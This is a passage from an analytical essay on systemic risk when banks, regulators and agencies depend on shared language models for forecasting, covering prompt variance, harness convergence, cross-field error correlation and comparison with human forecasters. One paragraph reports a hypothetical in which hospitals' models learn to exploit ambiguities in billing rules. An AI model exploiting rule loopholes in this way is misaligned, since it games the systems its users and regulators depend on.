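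A bank can avoid unannounced changes by running an open-weight model itself. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) recommends doing this for research that others need to repeat. But an old model's knowledge gradually goes out of date. Metaculus cites a benchmark on which accuracy on true-or-false questions fell by 21.5% over four years as the models' training data aged.

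### How much variety wording and harnesses add

Unlike a weather model, which gives the same forecast however it is requested, a language model gives varying answers, but recent tests suggest that they vary less than people commonly assume. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) ran a forecasting system five times on each of 50 prediction market questions. With GPT-5.4, the standard deviation of the probabilities for a question averaged 4.1 percentage points. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) collected three forecasts for each of 6,075 survey responses, and about 96% of the variance was between survey responses rather than between repeated forecasts for the same response.

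The wording of a prompt also seems to affect forecasts less than the question being asked. *Interpreting the Interpreter* (2025) tested 15 variations of a prompt for predicting how traders would react to European Central Bank press conferences. Most of the variation in the predictions came from differences between the conferences. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), most models' calibration stayed stable when the prompt changed.

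Better models may be even less sensitive to wording. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), equivalent descriptions of the same choice led weaker models to different decisions, while the strongest model stayed closest to its instructions. Lower sensitivity makes a model more dependable for each user, but it also removes some of the accidental variety in the answers different users get.

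Variation in a language model's answers offers little protection against a bias they share. Suppose a country has a 30% chance of default, but a model's typical answer is 15%. Ten banks use the model with different prompts, and their forecasts have a standard deviation of 4 points. If each bank sells the country's bonds when its forecast exceeds 25%, there is only about a 6% chance that any of them sells. If the limit is 15%, about half of them sell. Random differences can therefore lead banks to different decisions when the typical forecast is close to the limit, but the average forecast is still 15 points too low.

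Telling a model to answer as several different people doesn't seem to help much. Metaculus found little or no improvement when it tried this, although its tests were small.

Harnesses add larger differences. Metaculus estimates that a good harness improves accuracy as much as nine months of progress in base models. But better accuracy doesn't imply more independent errors. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) compared 23 combinations of harnesses and base models, using four base models from different companies. The combinations answered between 69.5% and 73.8% of multiple-choice forecasting questions correctly, but these averages don't show whether they missed the same questions.

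Developers may also converge on the same harness. Metaculus publishes advice on what successful bots have in common, such as using several search sources, averaging several forecasts and avoiding extreme probabilities. Each developer has good reason to follow this advice, but if everyone does, the harnesses will become more alike.

### One model in many fields

The Gaussian copula could mislead investors, but hospitals did not use it to plan for epidemics. A general language model can answer questions about loans, hospital admissions and cyberattacks, so a single fault might affect its answers about all three.

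Even a fault that causes only a small share of each institution's failures could make simultaneous failures much more common. Suppose a bank regulator, a health ministry and a security agency each get a badly wrong forecast in 5% of years. If their failures are independent, all three fail in the same year about once in 8,000 years. If one failure in five comes from a fault in a model they share, all three fail together about once in a century, although each still fails in only 5% of years. A government that could manage any one of these emergencies might not be able to manage all three at once.

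There is little evidence yet that language models' forecasting failures are linked across fields. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that models' forecasting ability differs from field to field, and that adding news improves accuracy in some fields and reduces it in others. This suggests that one change to a model or its sources need not harm every field at once. But the study also identified some general errors, such as giving too much weight to rumours and recent events, which could cause problems in any field where rumours spread quickly.

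Ross and colleagues give a hypothetical example, without data, of how the problem might arise in health insurance. Hospitals' models could all learn to exploit the same ambiguity in billing rules, while insurers' models all learn to reject the resulting claims. The researchers leave open whether their results from simulated markets apply to other fields.

Specialised models also limit the danger for now. In the studies that Xu and colleagues reviewed, no system based on a language model beat the specialised models at the main weather and epidemic forecasting tasks. A health ministry that uses an epidemic model for forecasts and a language model to summarise the news is less exposed to the language model's errors than one that uses the language model for both.

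Researchers could test whether a model links errors across fields by comparing its forecasts in several fields with strong reference forecasts, both before and after an update. If its errors in lending and health rise together after the update, the model has linked risks that used to be separate.

### What people would do instead

Human forecasters also fail together, as economists have in most recessions, so the risk of sharing a language model has to be weighed against the risk of relying on people. Suppose analysts at ten banks each make a disastrous forecast in 10% of years, including 6% in which all ten do. A shared model that misleads all ten banks in 4% of years would make both individual and joint failures less common. But if the analysts all fail together in only 1% of years, the same model would cut the average number of failures from 1 to 0.4 a year while making a failure of all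 ten four times as likely.

Nobody seems to have measured both rates on the same events. The evidence suggests that AI systems are more accurate on average than most people. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recalls the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that political experts' forecasts were barely better than chance. On ForecastBench's index, where always answering 50% scores 50, ordinary people average 62.8, the best specialised AI systems 68.8 and superforecasters 68.9. Few institutions have superforecasters, so a good AI system would probably improve on the forecasts most of them use now.

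The best human forecasters may still be valuable because they can resist a shared mistake. Good Judgment cites the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, when futures prices swung sharply to imply that the Federal Reserve would stop raising interest rates. Its superforecasters barely changed their forecasts, and they were right. An AI system that relies on market prices would probably have changed its forecast along with the market. This is a single example chosen by the company itself, but it shows the kind of independence a bank should look for in a human reviewer.

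People can also forecast with a model's help. Metaculus cites an experiment with 991 people in which an AI assistant improved accuracy by 24–28%. But people who consult the same assistant may start to make the same mistakes. Harford says that much of the value of forecasting comes from thinking a problem through, which people lose if a machine does it for them. An institution that stops making its own forecasts may eventually have nobody who can tell when the model is wrong.

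### Which lessons carry over

| Lesson from the older cases | Does it apply? | What is different for language models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement doesn't show that forecasts are right | Yes | Fluent explanations can make agreement even more persuasive |
| Separate models can fail through shared inputs | Yes | The inputs include news searches and market prices |
| A good record in calm times says little about a crisis | Yes | The most capable models may not be the best in a crisis |
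| Publish the assumptions so that critics can check them | With changes | Critics have to test the model's answers to invented cases |
| Validate a model before using it | With changes | Users have to repeat the tests regularly, even if the model's name stays the same |
| Score forecasts against outcomes, as weather centres do | With changes | This works for short-term questions but not for rare events |
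| Use more than one supplier | With changes | Buyers have to check that the models' errors differ |
| Stop sellers of securities from paying for their own ratings | No | Users already pay for the forecasts |
| Remove the model from laws and regulations | No | No rule seems to require its use so far |
| Assume that users' reactions don't affect the outcome, as in weather forecasting | No, in markets | Many users may trade on the same forecast |

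The advice to use more than one supplier is the most disputed. Ross and colleagues argue that it misses the main problem, which is that more capable models behave more alike, whoever makes them. But their sample was small, and *Machine Spirits* found large differences between models. A bank can test whether the two models it is considering behave alike, including on questions about crises, without settling the general argument.
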